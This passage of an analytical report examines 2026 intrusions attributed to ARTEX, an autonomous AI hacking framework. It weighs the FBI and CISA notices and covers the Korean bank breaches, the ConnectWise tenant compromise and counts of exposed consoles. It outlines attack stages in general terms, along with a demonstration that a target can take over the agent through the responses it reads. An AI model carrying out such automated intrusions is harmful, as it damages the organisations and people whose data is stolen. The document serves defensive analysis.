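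The attackers reached the systems for creating accounts and for submitting CSS Profile applications. They obtained basic information about some users and, in some cases, could request password resets. The College Board found no evidence that they had reached test scores or test materials. It stopped new registrations, took the CSS Profile offline and asked colleges to be flexible about deadlines. It hasn't disclosed how many accounts the breach affected.

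Otto's sentence would be more accurate if it said that unnamed sources have linked the CIA breach to ARTEX, that the College Board tentatively suspects ARTEX or something like it, and that the basis for including the Treasury is unknown.

### Breaches that share only their timing

The breach of Defense Department personnel data affected more people than any other in the table. It exposed names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and job specialties, among other records. Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026) reports that it affected nearly 2.8 million living people and 294,000 who have died, or just under 3.1 million in total. ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026) has a slightly lower figure in its headline, perhaps because it counts only the living.

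ARTEX is unlikely to explain the Pentagon breach. The data was exposed for nine months, according to TechSpot's *Pentagon data breach exposed data on more than 3 million people* (2026). The news came out on 28 September, so the exposure must have begun by late December 2025, about half a year before ARTEX appeared. Attackers could have had another AOF at that time, or could have used ARTEX later to collect data that was already exposed, but there is no public evidence for either theory.

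The main clue about the Justice Department breach suggests an ordinary criminal gang. The breach affected the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and the web address of the story Greig cites includes the words "qilin-ransomware". Qilin is a gang that breaks into networks and demands money. A ransomware gang can use an AOF as easily as a spy agency can, so an AOF may still have been involved, but the breach is a poor match for the reports about Chinese hackers.

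Less is clear about the other two cases on Greig's list. *Politico* reported the Transportation breach on 14 October, and the story's URL contains the names "Motus" and "Senture", presumably the systems or companies involved. The attack on the federal bankruptcy courts, also in October, caused an outage. Greig mentions both to show how many breaches there had been, and doesn't claim that AI agents were behind either.

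Two other incidents from October were probably not the work of Chinese hackers using ARTEX. A hacktivist group (hackers with a political cause) calling itself the Department of Peace claimed responsibility for leaking personnel records from the Department of Homeland Security. It described the leak as a response to Secretary Markwayne Mullin's pledge to intensify immigration enforcement. The same month, officials suspected Iran of a series of cyberattacks on freezers at military bases. Nextgov reported both incidents.

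### Which of these CISA could have been counting

The Defense Department, the CIA, ODNI and the courts are outside the FCEB group, so CISA probably didn't count the CIA breach, which is the best-supported government case. CISA and the *Times* may therefore both be right without either confirming the other's account.

Unnamed officials suspect ARTEX in both the FBI and Agriculture Department breaches. If they are right, and if CISA helped with the response, these breaches are among CISA's "numerous incidents". Both agencies belong to the FCEB group, the FBI as part of the Justice Department, although the bureau also does intelligence work and CISA may treat some of its systems differently.

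At FinCEN, by contrast, CISA's response is confirmed, but there is no public evidence of an AOF. No breach yet has public evidence for both parts of CISA's statement, the tool and the response. Nobody outside government can therefore use these cases to check CISA's account, though this isn't a reason to doubt the agency, which can see a great deal that reporters can't.

The College Board is not a government body, and it isn't obvious that CISA would class it as critical infrastructure.

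### State and local governments

The best-known cases are all federal, but there were also state incidents in the same period. On 20 November, The Record, the news site Greig writes for, reported an incident that affected the West Virginia Legislature's IT systems. The headline doesn't mention AI, so this is another case linked to these tools only by its timing.

The NCIC breach also matters to state and local police, who depend on the database, but the compromised system was federal, not part of their own networks. When CISA refers to attacks on SLTT governments, it presumably means attacks on systems those governments run themselves.

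### The mid-November outages

Several failures in mid-November that looked unrelated added to the impression that AI agents were attacking the country. Microsoft 365 went down on Thursday, 12 November. On Friday, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for hours, and the FBI published its advisory about ARTEX. Large banks had problems on Monday. On Tuesday, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, confirmed disruptions to some of its internal systems.

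The FBI's Dallas office then shared the advisory on X, where the post got more than five million views. Many readers evidently took it as an explanation for the outages, and the FBI had to clarify that it had released the advisory the week before.

Stanton reported on 17 November that officials had not linked any of the outages to ARTEX or indicated that cyberattacks or AI were responsible. The FAA's outage involved faulty networking equipment, and Microsoft blamed a technical issue. The NSA said its disruption had occurred during scheduled maintenance but did not explain exactly what went wrong. House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said it was "too premature to know" whether there was any malicious activity and asked for a briefing.

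Hackers definitely carried out one attack that week. They used a flaw in Optimizely, a service companies use to test and adjust their websites, to insert malicious code into sites associated with at least 178 organizations, including CNN, Zoom and Equifax. Stanton found no evidence connecting ARTEX with this attack either. Skinner writes that the outages affected systems at the Department of Agriculture, which reported a cybersecurity incident, while officials attributed most of the other disruptions to technical problems.

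It is unclear whether the NSA disruption was a breach. The agency attributed it to maintenance, but a week later, on 24 November, Starks counted it among a "series of intrusions affecting U.S. security agencies". Starks doesn't explain the discrepancy in that article. Without more evidence, the disruption shouldn't be listed as a breach.

In a separate CyberScoop story, Starks reported a growing consensus that the rush to patch flaws found by AI had helped cause the outages. Security updates can break working systems, and organizations that install many in a hurry have less time to test each one. Trump administration officials said that cyberattacks were not directly to blame.

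## ARTEX and the FBI's two warnings about it

An FBI official saw no connection between ARTEX and the mid-November outages, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). The confusion about a connection came from a technical warning, which the FBI calls a FLASH, issued on 13 November, 17 days before CISA's alert. The FLASH is far more detailed than that alert. On 5 December, the FBI also issued a public notice about AI-driven attacks in general.

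### Release, withdrawal and copies

A user called "Autumn-27" published ARTEX on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The FBI's FLASH, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dates the release to July. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates it to August, but Greig wrote July twelve days later. The FBI estimates that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars (users' bookmarks) within ten weeks. If those weeks ended when the developer withdrew the code on 8 October, they began on 30 July, which could explain the August date.

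The FBI refers to the developer only by account name. Greig, linking to *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the press has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. Neither the FBI nor Greig accuses the developer of taking part in an attack, and the tool's stated purpose was authorized testing.

On 8 October the developer said on GitHub that malicious actors had abused ARTEX, denied responsibility for their crimes, and took the code down. The developer also said that the project would become closed source, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). This meant that the public could no longer read or copy the code, but the developer could still work on the program and sell it.

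The withdrawal came too late to stop the tool from spreading. Anyone who had downloaded ARTEX had a complete copy that ran on their own server, and the license to share code matters little to a criminal. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. By 24 November, it had more than 6,900 forks (copies under other users' accounts) and nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times the FBI's estimate for the original.

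On 20 November, a week after the FLASH, users forked the translation about once every two minutes, according to The Hacker News. The FBI's post about the FLASH had just reached millions of people on X, so the warning itself probably created some of the interest. Forking a project takes a couple of clicks and doesn't require running it, so many of these people may only have been curious.

ARTEX also has a paid version, which the FBI calls ARTEX PRO, and at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of the tool, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*. The Hacker News lists a program with nearly the same name among the renamed copies, so it is unclear whether the original developer is connected to the commercial product.

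### Design and choice of model

The FBI describes ARTEX as an autonomous platform with several specialized agents, as is usual for these frameworks. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI*, adds that the agents break an attack into steps whose results they can check. The operator follows their work on a built-in web console.

According to the FBI, operators can connect ARTEX to outside models including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that researchers examined, and the Flash family from the Chinese company DeepSeek dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models' capabilities, their relatively low cost and an apparent lack of safeguards against this kind of work.

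Cost matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent sends the model a request after every action, including the many that fail. An intrusion with hundreds of failed attempts therefore takes hundreds of requests. Some attackers avoid paying for them. Greig reports that Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services. The groups then used the stolen credentials to run the model in their search for more credentials.

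The finding about DeepSeek also means that American AI companies can detect less, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't see requests sent to DeepSeek. DeepSeek also publishes models that people can run on their own machines, where no provider sees the requests.

The FBI doesn't say how many systems the researchers examined. The researchers could only examine systems they had found and gotten into, and those may have belonged to the more careless attackers. A spy agency that hides its servers well might prefer a different model.

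### What the November notice reports

In the FLASH, the FBI writes that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" have used ARTEX since at least August against organizations around the world. It lists ten targeted sectors, including finance, healthcare, semiconductors, law firms and government, but doesn't say which countries' governments were targeted. It singles out two campaigns, the attacks on South Korean financial institutions and the compromise of ConnectWise, a US maker of IT management software.

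Most of the FLASH's evidence is in a table of observed activity. In general terms, the attackers did the following:

- **Reconnaissance:** they scanned systems for weaknesses, searched websites for unlisted pages and tested what various cloud credentials would let them do.
- **Initial access:** they exploited flaws in web applications, used weak, leaked or stolen passwords, and came in through the accounts of suppliers and partners.
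- **Foothold:** they installed remote-control software and took over accounts by resetting passwords.
- **Privileged access:** they stole or forged credentials and created accounts with administrator rights.
- **Reconnaissance inside the network:** they cataloged more than 110,000 entries in directories of users and machines, and looked for computers without a particular security product.
- **Lateral movement:** they tried to reach the servers that control logins, but security software on the machines blocked them.

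The table supports CISA's claim that attackers' techniques haven't changed. The FBI matched each stage to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of known attack techniques, and apparently didn't need any new entries. This support is limited because the entries are broad. "Exploit Public-Facing Application", for example, covers attacks through both a ten-year-old flaw and a previously unknown one.

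The FBI also writes in the FLASH that ARTEX "excels at" finding weaknesses in peripheral systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps, which get less attention than an organization's main applications.

Much of the FLASH compiles other people's research. The FBI footnotes most of its general claims, and Greig traces one of them, a count of ARTEX consoles, to the security company Censys. The claim that some intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours has the same footnote as the ConnectWise case, which Microsoft investigated. Treating the FBI, Microsoft and Censys as three independent sources would therefore count some of the evidence twice. Most of the table has no footnotes, so readers can't tell which activity the FBI's own investigators saw.

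The FBI also seems to have corrected a sentence in the FLASH. In one version, the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. The text that Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced on 19 November has "resulted in attempted sign-ins to" instead. An attempted sign-in may fail, so the first version could have made the damage look much greater than it was.

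Some claims in the FLASH are about what ARTEX could do, but the heading "Observed Capabilities and Potential Uses" makes them hard to separate from what the FBI observed. The FLASH says that agents "can" map trust relationships between organizations and that attackers "can" use ARTEX to move from a small supplier into a larger company. Greig writes that the agents "have shown an ability" to map these relationships. That may be right, since the FBI's table includes the abuse of trust between two organizations' cloud accounts, but this is evidence of using such a relationship rather than of mapping them systematically.

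### Where ARTEX falls short

The FBI writes that ARTEX produces large volumes of conspicuous traffic that may set off alarms, and Microsoft's researchers found that by default it does nothing to hide its activity, according to Greig. A careful human intruder might try one password an hour to avoid attention, whereas ARTEX sends many different requests in a short time and immediately tries variations on those that fail.

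The FBI warns that attackers may reach their goal before defenders can coordinate a response. An alarm that goes off at two in the morning is of little use if the first analyst looks at it at eight, but it could be enough if software automatically disconnects the affected machine.

The blocked lateral movement is the FLASH's best evidence that ordinary defenses work. The attackers tried several methods to reach the login servers, and endpoint protection, the security software on individual machines, stopped them. But the FBI doesn't say how many intrusions this covers, which could be just one. Some attackers did get deep into a network, because elsewhere in the table the FBI lists remote control of internal database servers and the theft of a key that can be used to forge logins across a Windows network.

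Sources other than the FLASH suggest that most attempts fail. Microsoft said that most of the targeting by the group behind the ConnectWise attack was unsuccessful, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign by Vapor Panda, a group based in China. The group targeted more than 200 organizations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them, or fewer than one in twenty, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). That is still a serious result for an espionage group, because trying the other 190 or so probably took little effort.

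The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that two research teams demonstrated how a system under attack by ARTEX can run code inside the part of the tool that holds the operator's credentials. An agent has to read whatever its target sends back, which gives the target a way to influence it. The demonstrations don't establish that any victim has used this against a real attacker.

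### What the December notice adds

The FBI published its second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), on a Saturday. It covers "ARTEX and other SI frameworks" and adds law enforcement to the sectors under attack. Skinner notes that the bureau announced no arrests or charges and didn't identify any culprits.

The full title, which continues "and Private Sector", is more specific than the notice's text, where the FBI writes only that attackers have targeted organizations "globally", including government and law enforcement. The words "US Government" in the title are the closest the FBI comes in either notice to confirming CISA's statement about federal agencies.

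The FBI dates these campaigns to "at least October 2026", but in November it had dated malicious use of ARTEX to at least August. Since AI-enabled attacks as a whole must have started by August, the October date probably refers to a particular set of recent campaigns, which the FBI doesn't otherwise identify.

This time the FBI had evidence of its own. It says it based its advice on recognizing ARTEX on "reports made to the FBI and FBI investigations". It also describes scripts on the attackers' servers for testing logins and guessing passwords, so somebody must have examined those servers or obtained files from them. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the notice includes 102 network addresses linked to the activity. The FBI cautions that such addresses can pass to innocent users.

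The activity linked to those addresses was mostly early steps in an intrusion, such as looking for login pages and testing passwords. The attackers' files included saved responses from websites that had refused them access. These details are better evidence of widespread probing than of successful breaches, although the FBI mentions data theft in its summary.

### Telling ARTEX from other agents

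According to the December notice, AI agents typically make decisions faster than people, quickly modify requests that fail, and use new credentials as they find them. The FBI also lists signs of ARTEX in particular, including sudden bursts of traffic, account names created within seconds, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label that a program sends to a website to identify itself.

The bursts are of limited use for this purpose. The FBI notes that one kind, rapid requests to several APIs, may also come from other agents. The name is much more distinctive but easy to remove, and the FBI warns that attackers may change their labels to reassuring words such as "authorized". According to The Hacker News, the security company ReversingLabs studied 184 attackers' versions of ARTEX from 11 forks and found agents that kept changing their labels and replaced blocked addresses within minutes.

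Microsoft considers behavior the most reliable sign of ARTEX. Behavior also outlasts other signs, but it is the least useful for distinguishing ARTEX from its competitors, because another framework with a similar design would probably behave in much the same way. Investigators also cannot expect to find the program on a victim's machine, because it runs on the attacker's server.

This helps explain why so many statements about ARTEX are tentative. If the attackers removed the name, a victim can't be much more precise than the College Board was when it said "ARTEX or similar." The officials who told the *Times* that hackers had "likely" used ARTEX against the CIA may have had a similar problem, unless they had access to the attackers' servers.

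### Who directs the attacks

The FBI wrote in November that ARTEX requires "minimal human interaction beyond initial objective setting". A person still sets the goal, which normally means choosing the target. The FBI was describing how the software works, and it doesn't report how often operators intervened during real intrusions.

In December, the FBI called such attacks "largely automated". Its summary and technical details don't mention who chooses the targets or whether anyone approves the agents' actions. The FBI also wrote that attackers use AI to "streamline" multiple phases of an intrusion, whereas in November it had written "automate". "Streamline" is weaker, though the change may only reflect a different writer's choice of word.

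News reports departed from this wording in opposite directions. The Hacker News writes that "human attackers still direct them". Because this appears near the top of the article, readers could easily attribute it to the FBI. The article later adds the outlet's own assessment that people chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the campaigns documented so far. Constantin writes that the FBI said the tools automate "every step" from the first scan to data theft, but the FBI wrote "multiple phases".

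The view of CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, is closer to Constantin's. According to Greig, Moses said frameworks like ARTEX had moved from experiments to sustained operations "with minimal human intervention". Amazon had investigated actual campaigns, so its view deserves more weight than a description of the software. But "minimal" could mean one instruction a week or one every ten minutes, and that difference greatly affects how many targets a small group can attack.

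### Counting consoles

Nobody knows how many people use ARTEX. Researchers can count some of its consoles, though, because operators host their own and many leave them reachable from the public internet.

Censys, which scans the public internet, counted 1,465 hosts with exposed consoles in early November, according to its own post, *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026). The FBI gives "over 1,600" exposed consoles, a figure Greig traces to the same research. The numbers may differ because Censys updated its count or because some hosts run more than one console.

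The Hacker News links to a later, much higher count on the website of the security company Intezer. Researchers searched internet crawl data from 1 June to 24 November for the small icon that browsers show for every version of the console. They found it at 8,427 addresses, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

The higher figure includes every console seen over almost six months, even if it disappeared after a day, so it does not show that the number of consoles grew fivefold in three weeks. About 4,200 were online in the final week, which is the better number to compare with the Censys figure. That still suggests rapid growth, although the two teams used different data and perhaps different ways of recognizing a console.

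The Hacker News writes that withdrawing the code had the opposite of its intended effect, but the figures establish only that the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading. New consoles went from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. But use was already growing quickly, since 831 consoles had appeared before 8 October, most of them probably in September and early October, at around 150 a week. In the weeks that followed, ARTEX also got a great deal of publicity and an English translation.

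Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less, and 1,458 lasted at least 30 days. These figures understate how long people keep the consoles, because roughly half of them first appeared after 25 October, too late to reach 30 days before the data ended.

The counts include a console twice if it moves to a new address and miss any console behind a firewall. Of the consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. Language is a poor guide to who runs a console, though, because an English speaker could have installed the Chinese version, or a Chinese speaker the English one.

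More importantly, the number of consoles doesn't measure the number of attacks. A bank's security team might install ARTEX to find out whether its alarms would detect it, aim it at a test server and delete it the following week. That console would be counted even though nobody had broken the law, while a spy agency could attack 200 ministries from a console behind a firewall without adding to the count.

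The headline of Poireault (2026), *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, does not make this distinction, but the article's summary more carefully states that use "could be spreading" far beyond the reported campaigns. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies ran alongside other malicious tools. Those roughly 150 systems are more suspicious than the rest, but professional testers also keep several attack tools on one server.

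### Salt Typhoon and other state-backed users

The best public evidence about who uses ARTEX comes from Microsoft. The summary of its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, lists six groups that have used the tool to speed up their existing work. According to Faisal, four are linked to China (Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Storm-0940 and Storm-3358) and two to North Korea (Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet).

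Salt Typhoon is the best known of them. US agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024. It allegedly gained access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. Greig reports that Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, both of which Microsoft considers state-backed, have added ARTEX to their tools. Microsoft says ARTEX is used for network reconnaissance, attacks on credentials and the exploitation of web applications.

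A group that could break into nine telecommunications companies without ARTEX already has skilled attackers, so it presumably wants the tool to save their time. That motive fits CISA's claim about speed and scale better than the FBI's emphasis on attackers with little expertise, though both kinds of user exist.

Greig also quotes Microsoft as saying that ARTEX "can" go from reconnaissance to lasting privileged access in minutes. That is a claim about the tool's capability, and it might be based on a test. In Faisal's version of the statement, ARTEX has done this "in some cases".

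The report came out the day after the news of the CIA breach. Greig mentions both, but doesn't report that Microsoft linked any of the six groups to the breach. Officials suspect China-affiliated hackers in the breach, and Microsoft found Chinese groups using ARTEX, but anyone can download the tool, so its use in an attack does little to identify the attacker.

Microsoft based its finding on its own investigations, and outsiders can't check most of it. But Microsoft runs cloud services that many of the targets use, so it is well placed to see such attacks.

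### How the FBI's account compares with CISA's

The FBI's notices fill several gaps in CISA's alert by giving a starting month, a list of sectors, two named campaigns, the models attackers prefer and technical traces that defenders can search for. CISA's four examples of incidents to rehearse for are attacks on public-facing systems, account takeovers, APIs that fail to check who is making a request, and exposed passwords. The FLASH had already reported all four, so the examples match what attackers have done with ARTEX, although CISA may have taken them from the FBI rather than from its own cases.

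CISA names the groups of US organizations whose incidents it responded to, but the FBI doesn't break down its US cases this way. Neither agency discloses how many incidents there were or how many attackers got in.

When the FBI explained on X why it had released the FLASH, it wrote of criminals and state actors using AI "to run familiar techniques at machine speed", which is almost exactly what CISA wrote two weeks later. CISA recommends the FBI's warning to its readers and may have relied on it, so their agreement about techniques adds only a little to the evidence. CISA's statement about US incidents, however, is based on the agency's own response work.

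## Two ARTEX campaigns: South Korean finance and ConnectWise customers

The FBI singles out two campaigns in its FLASH. In the first, attackers took personal data from South Korean banks and other financial companies. In the second, they used an American company's backup service to try to get into its customers' Microsoft accounts. Nothing public indicates that CISA counted either among its "numerous incidents", but investigators have published much more about them than about any breach of a US agency.

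### Seven Korean firms, then sixteen

The Korean breaches came to light on 30 September 2026, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). Park (2026) reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that attackers had hit seven financial firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people by 5 October. The next day, Smalley reported at least 68,000, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

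Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). These three major banks account for well under half of the 67,000 people affected, so most must have been customers of other firms. Attackers also targeted Woori Bank. They may have failed to get in, since *The Korea Times* indexed that case as a "hacking attempt" and several others as data breaches.

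The data exposed at Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. A fraudster who knows someone's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as their bank.

The count had risen by 14 October, when South Korea's Financial Services Commission said that suspected AI-driven attacks had affected 16 firms since the start of the month and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The victims now included savings banks, electronic payment providers and cryptocurrency businesses. The number of people affected may be lower than the number of records, since someone with accounts at two firms could appear twice.

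The FBI nevertheless gave the figure of about 67,000 people on 13 November, a month after the commission's update. It may have counted only the attacks that investigators had firmly tied to ARTEX. More likely it relied on reports from the first week of October, in which case its figure was already out of date.

### How the attackers got in

The FBI's claim that ARTEX is good at finding neglected, peripheral systems is consistent with what is public about the Korean cases. *The Korea Times* indexed its 5 October article under attacks on banks' contractors and loan agents, and under credential stuffing, which means trying passwords that leaked from other websites. A loan application system would also hold data such as incomes and loan limits, which an attacker could take without reaching the systems that move money.

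Regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms by 8 October and found security deficiencies at 130, nearly one in four. Park doesn't say how serious the deficiencies were, but the figure supports CISA's view that AOFs mostly exploit familiar weaknesses.

### How investigators recognized ARTEX

Korean investigators had found traces of ARTEX by 7 October, and authorities had identified 33 network addresses that the attackers used. According to Smalley, President Lee Jae Myung said "signs have emerged" that AI agents were involved in at least some of the attacks.

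The best evidence came from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that the attacker had used ARTEX with models from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and xAI "in separate Claude Code sessions", according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). CrowdStrike almost certainly saw records from the attacker's side, because a bank's logs would show the requests that reached it but not which language model generated them.

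The FBI's footnotes also support the identification, because one of the three sources cited for the Korean attacks is used again in its analysis of ARTEX systems under attackers' control. This makes the identification firmer than the College Board's "ARTEX or similar", which seems to be based on how the intruders behaved.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, but people can connect it to other companies' models, so its name doesn't establish that Claude did any of the work. The sessions do suggest that a person was giving instructions to a coding tool as well as running ARTEX.

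According to Coker's (2026) summary of CrowdStrike's findings in *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*, ARTEX found weaknesses and compromised particular services. A person presumably chose South Korean finance as the target and set up the models. It is unclear how often that person intervened during the attacks.

President Lee also said that AI now lets people without specialized skills hack easily. That may be true in general, but this attacker may have had relevant training. According to the index terms for Lee's article of 8 October, one Claude Code session involved a security researcher's résumé, which could have been the attacker's own or someone else's.

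Accounts of who was responsible became more definite as they spread. CrowdStrike identified a possible Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, and the web address of its post includes the words "unknown threat actor". Two weeks later, Coker called the attacker "China-based". On 8 October the police were still investigating whether the attacker was one person or an organized group. Greig reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of the incidents.

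### Microsoft's post of 6 November is about another group

Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) is about a group that Microsoft calls Storm-3358, not the Korean attacks its title might suggest. Jones (2026) reports in *Financially motivated threat cluster uses AI-enabled tools against banking sector* that the group is based in Cambodia and has used ARTEX since October against banks and other companies in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. The group exploited website flaws, including one that let anyone upload files, and then installed remote-control software. It combined ARTEX with conventional tools.

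Jones lists the Korean bank attacks separately from Storm-3358's and reports no link between them. The two campaigns share a tool, an industry and a motive, so a link would not be surprising, but the Korean breaches surfaced on 30 September, before the date Microsoft gives for the start of Storm-3358's attacks.

The headline of Microsoft's post calls Storm-3358 "cybercriminals". Faisal later described all six ARTEX users that Microsoft listed on 25 November, including Storm-3358, as state-backed, but the list includes both criminals and state-backed groups.

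### How the ConnectWise attack worked

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, companies that run IT systems for other organizations. Its Cloud Backup product (formerly SkyKick) copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. To do this, it needs standing permission to sign in to each customer's tenant, the customer's own part of Microsoft's cloud.

Customers approve this permission once. After that, the application signs in with its own credentials, and no human user has to be logged in. Anyone who steals those credentials can sign in the same way to every customer that has approved the application, as happened in October.

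Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, blamed Storm-0940 for the ConnectWise attack. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese state. ("Storm" is Microsoft's label for groups it is still learning about.) Storm-0940 has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. According to Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026), it had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organizations around the world since at least September.

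Just before the ConnectWise attack, the group tried and failed to guess passwords. In the four days to 14 October, Microsoft saw more than 151,000 failed logins against 327 accounts at eight organizations. Greig reports that more than 111,000 of them came on 11 October, and that nearly 98% of the activity consisted of lockout responses. The attackers mostly tried accounts that had already locked them out, so the high volume isn't a sign of intelligent behavior.

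According to Kapko, Storm-0940 targeted ConnectWise the next day, using the same infrastructure. Microsoft linked the two campaigns by matching network addresses that ConnectWise had published with ones from its own investigations. A different attacker could have taken over the addresses, but it would be quite a coincidence for that to happen within a day.

The dates on ConnectWise's side are less tidy:

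- EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) reports that ConnectWise "found unauthorized access" to the application's credentials on 14 October.
- Coker has the company noticing suspicious activity on 15 October and discovering the unauthorized access on 17 October.
- McCallion (2026), in *ConnectWise breach*, dates the detection to 16 October.

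Most of this can be reconciled if 14 October was the day the access happened and ConnectWise worked that out afterwards. The access more clearly ended on 17 October, when ConnectWise disabled seven application identities at 07:00 UTC and took Cloud Backup and two related services offline. The attackers therefore had access for roughly two days.

Thousands of service providers lost access to Cloud Backup. The service was fully back on 28 October, according to *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026). ConnectWise's chief technology officer said providers needed five to ten minutes per tenant to restore the application's permissions (Burke, 2026, *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running*). At that rate, a provider with 100 clients would have needed between 8 and 17 hours.

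Even unaffected providers had to check whether the attack had reached them. One in New York spent several hours confirming that its customers were safe, according to *MSPs Scramble To Determine Microsoft 365 Tenant Impact* (Burke, 2026).

### What the agents contributed

Microsoft says ARTEX sped up scanning, password guessing and the abuse of the stolen application credentials. It also says that in some tenants, after signing in, AI agents explored the customer's directory, changed application credentials so that the attackers could come back later, and made changes involving privileged roles.

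The mass sign-ins are the least convincing evidence that agents mattered, because an ordinary script can try a stolen credential at thousands of tenants, and attackers have automated password guessing for decades. The work inside the tenants is stronger evidence. Each customer sets up its directory differently, so the attacker has to examine each one and decide what is worth changing. A human team could do this in a few tenants over two days, and agents could plausibly do it in many more, though Microsoft hasn't given a number.

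It is also unclear how the attackers first got ConnectWise's credentials, which made all the later steps possible, and whether ARTEX was involved.

### Did the attackers get into 2,250 tenants?

The FBI most likely changed "enabled access to" to "attempted sign-ins" between 16 November, when a saved copy of the FLASH still had the first wording, and 19 November, when JC Post, a local news site, republished the FLASH with the second. JC Post's copy omits some of the footnote numbers, but the site would have had little reason to rewrite this one technical phrase. The FBI doesn't appear to have explained the change.

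The later wording matches the findings of Microsoft, the original investigator, which reported attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants and follow-on activity in "multiple customer environments". Microsoft didn't say how many customers the attackers had compromised, according to Kapko. It also cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone viewed or stole data.

The mistake predates the FLASH. On 22 October, the day after Microsoft's post, Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) objected to a headline that said an AI agent had "hacked" all 2,250. Microsoft may have caused some of the confusion. It wrote, in a sentence Kapko quotes, that Storm-0940 used ARTEX "to reach more than 2,250 tenants", and readers could easily take "reach" to mean "get into".

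ConnectWise's statements don't include the missing number either. On 19 October, the company was investigating whether attackers had full access to clients' environments (Palmer, 2026, *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*). A day later, McCallion quoted it as saying it had seen "no successful threat activity" on its own environments, though its partners might still be at risk. The statement about its own environments is hard to reconcile with the theft of its application's credentials, unless ConnectWise meant only its internal network. On 21 October, it acknowledged Microsoft's findings. It has said the backup archives show no sign of compromise, but individual customers still had to check their own tenants.

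The difference in wording matters because a customer's response depends on how far the attackers got. A customer that saw only a failed sign-in has little to clean up. But if the attackers changed a customer's application credentials, they may still have access after ConnectWise has disabled the stolen ones.

The attackers could have entered anywhere from a few dozen of the 2,250 tenants to most of them. Their attempts may have failed less often than password guessing does, because they had real credentials for an application that customers had already approved. Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's targeting was unsuccessful, but EconoTimes applies this to the group's broader campaign against hundreds of organizations.

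This matters for CISA's alert too, because an incident needn't be a breach, and one campaign of this kind could produce many incidents but far fewer breaches. Microsoft lists government among the sectors that Storm-0940 targeted. Greig writes that the group breached organizations in government and other sectors, but Kapko and Coker list much the same sectors as targets. None of them says whether any US agency was targeted.

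### The 2,900 sign-ins a minute

The rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute was also widely repeated. Kapko reports it twice, as the peak rate of failures in the earlier password guessing and as the speed of the attack on ConnectWise's customers. The two peaks could have been equal by chance, but it seems more likely that Microsoft took the rate from the first attack and put it in the same sentence as the 2,250 tenants from the second.

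If so, the most quoted measure of the attack's speed comes from the part that failed. Even if the rate does belong to the ConnectWise attack, the attacker can't have kept it up for long with only one attempt per tenant. At 2,900 a minute, trying each of 2,250 tenants once would take about 47 seconds.

### Where the three-hour figure comes from

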